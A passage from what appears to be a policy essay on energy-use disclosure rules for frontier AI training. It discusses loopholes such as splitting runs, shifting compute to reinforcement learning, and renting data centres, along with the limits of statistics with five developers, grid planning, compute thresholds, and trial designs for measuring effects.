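Training abroad avoids the EU's data centre scheme but not the AI Act. A developer can avoid the Act's documentation duty by never releasing a model. Ostrovsky notes that companies use many times as much computing on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on final runs, so a rule that covers only released models leaves out much of the energy used.

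If a law applied only to training runs above a certain amount of energy, a developer could avoid it by splitting a run. With a limit of 50 GWh, for example, a developer could present a 54 GWh run as two separate stages of 27 GWh. The AI Act has no such minimum, and its 10^25 FLOP threshold counts a model's cumulative training computation, so pausing and restarting a run doesn't lower the count. The threshold still gives developers of open models a reason to stay just below it, because they then don't have to keep the energy record.

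Developers can also split a training run across several sites. Epoch AI has described how a 10-gigawatt run could use a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, although it expects developers to build larger single sites first. Site-level reports would then list a dozen energy totals without showing that they belonged to one model.

Shifting computation to another stage of development would be harder to notice. Say that a model uses 40 GWh for pre-training and 14 GWh for reinforcement learning, and that its successor uses 30 GWh for each:

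pre-training only: 40 → 30 GWh, a fall of 25%

both stages: 54 → 60 GWh, a rise of 11%

Under a rule limited to pre-training, a developer could report lower energy use by shifting computation to reinforcement learning. Kaplan raises a related problem with using pre-training loss to pace AI development, because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. A developer can also train a smaller model and let it work longer on each question. If that saves 10 GWh in training but adds 0.1 watt-hours to each query, the added energy use cancels the saving after 100 billion queries.

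A developer that rents chips may not have the meter readings for the electricity it uses, because the data centre's owner keeps them unless the law requires the owner to share them, as in Germany. For example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Clawdbytes (2026), a summary of an Epoch AI newsletter. Companies rent because they need capacity quickly, so such deals aren't evidence that they are avoiding disclosure.

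Developers may make any of these changes for technical reasons. A rule that counted all of a developer's computing, regardless of location or purpose, would be harder to avoid and would stop ordinary changes in method from looking like energy savings.

### Few developers and strong public interest

The best argument for expecting developers to respond to a public disclosure rule is that outsiders could easily compare what they disclose. Epoch AI counts five developers at the frontier of computing power (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI). One journalist could compare five numbers in an afternoon, but not thousands of CSRD reports. The public already worries about electricity bills and pollution from data centres, and developers or their landlords can meter the energy used. Most developers have published little about energy so far, and under the NFRD the companies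 that had reported least improved most.

However, AI developers would fight harder than most manufacturers to keep their figures confidential, and they would save little on energy compared with what they spend on chips. They are also trying to increase output quickly, whereas most of the companies in the carbon studies were in mature industries. It therefore seems plausible that a public, well-defined rule would improve efficiency slightly, but not that it would reduce total energy use.

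With only five developers, any effect would also be difficult to prove. Suppose a law made two of them publish and left the other three alone. There are ten possible pairs. If the law had no effect and each pair was equally likely to be covered, the covered pair would still make the two largest cuts one time in ten. That is too often to meet the usual 5% standard of statistical significance, however large the cuts. If the law covered all five, as the AI Act does when they sell in Europe, there would be no uncovered frontier developer to compare them with.

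### Reporting for other purposes

A reporting duty can be useful even if developers change nothing. Each purpose requires different information, and some of it can stay confidential.

| Purpose | Information needed | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the electricity grid | Current and expected power demand at each site | Grid operators and utilities |
| Tracking powerful models | Training computation and safety test results for each model | Regulators |
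| Informing residents | Electricity, water and pollution at each site | The public |
| Helping users choose | Energy per task | Users, when they pick a model |
| Changing how developers train | Comparable energy figures for all development work | Competitors, investors and the public |

Grid planners have the clearest need for better data. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that US data centres will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843. That 322 terawatt-hour range is almost twice what these data centres used in 2023. The forecast starts from planned equipment shipments and models how much electricity each device will use. Changing only the assumptions about AI servers, so that they are busier and draw more power when idle, raises the forecast to 782 terawatt-hours.

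Meter readings could settle much of that question, and grid planners could use them without making them public. But the planners would need readings from many others besides the leading developers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that those developers together probably still used less than half of the world's AI computing power.

Regulators who want to find risky models need to know how much computation was used in training more than how much energy was used. *Training Compute Thresholds* argues for using a threshold as a filter to pick out models that warrant notification and closer evaluation. Energy readings can help check the amount of computation a developer declares. If a developer declared 10^25 FLOP but metered 54 GWh, about five times what the worked case's assumptions imply, a regulator would have reason to ask why.

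Compute thresholds become less reliable filters as developers grow more efficient. According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss some capable models, and the company has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. But a lower threshold catches more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with large numbers of models or raise their thresholds over time.

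These uses can succeed even if energy consumption does not fall. A grid survey succeeds if forecasts improve, and a register of large runs succeeds if regulators find the models they need to examine.

### How to measure the effect

The most convincing test would be a randomised trial run by a large cloud company among customers that train models. The company would meter every customer's training jobs for a year, then assign the customers at random to three groups. The first group would receive no report. Each customer in the second would receive a private report comparing its energy use with that of similar customers. Customers in the third would receive the same kind of report, and the company would also publish their figures.

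Comparing the first two groups would show what customers learn from their own and their peers' figures, and comparing the last two would show what publication adds. No study of the EU directives could separate the two as cleanly.

The number of customers required depends on how much energy use varies for reasons that have nothing to do with the trial. A common rule of thumb is

customers per group ≈ 16 × (spread ÷ effect)²

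If energy per standard job typically varies by 30% after adjusting for the previous year, detecting an 8% cut would take about 16 × (0.30 ÷ 0.08)² = 225 customers in each of three groups, or 675 in all. Even 306 models above the EU's threshold would be too few, and models from the same developer aren't independent. The trial would have to rely mostly on smaller developers, who may have more waste to find and fewer secrets to protect than the leading developers.

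If the EU changed the law to publish the training figures that developers now keep on file, researchers could study the effect on the leading developers. Records from August 2025 until the change would provide a baseline, much as the EPA's unpublished figures did for Tomar. Researchers could then use difference-in-differences to compare energy per unit of computing in training runs with that in other AI work the same companies run on similar chips, such as choosing which advertisements to show. They would also need each developer's total energy use, to check whether energy saved in reported runs was instead used in unreported experiments. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiles public data on more than 500 systems worldwide, could help show whether work had moved to other sites.

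Measurement errors would have to be small for an effect of disclosure to be detectable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log every computing job and publish totals by type of work. They think developers could game a basic version under pressure, and that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If an error of that size changed from year to year, it could hide most of an 8% effect, though a constant error would largely cancel out in a before-and-after comparison.

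Researchers would also need access to confidential records and the freedom to report what they found. METR's assessment of Anthropic is a possible model. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose any removals and whether the conclusions depended on the missing evidence. Even with full access, a study of only five developers would be closer to five detailed case studies than a precise average. Interviews and internal documents could help show whether managers changed a training run because of the published figures or for some other reason.
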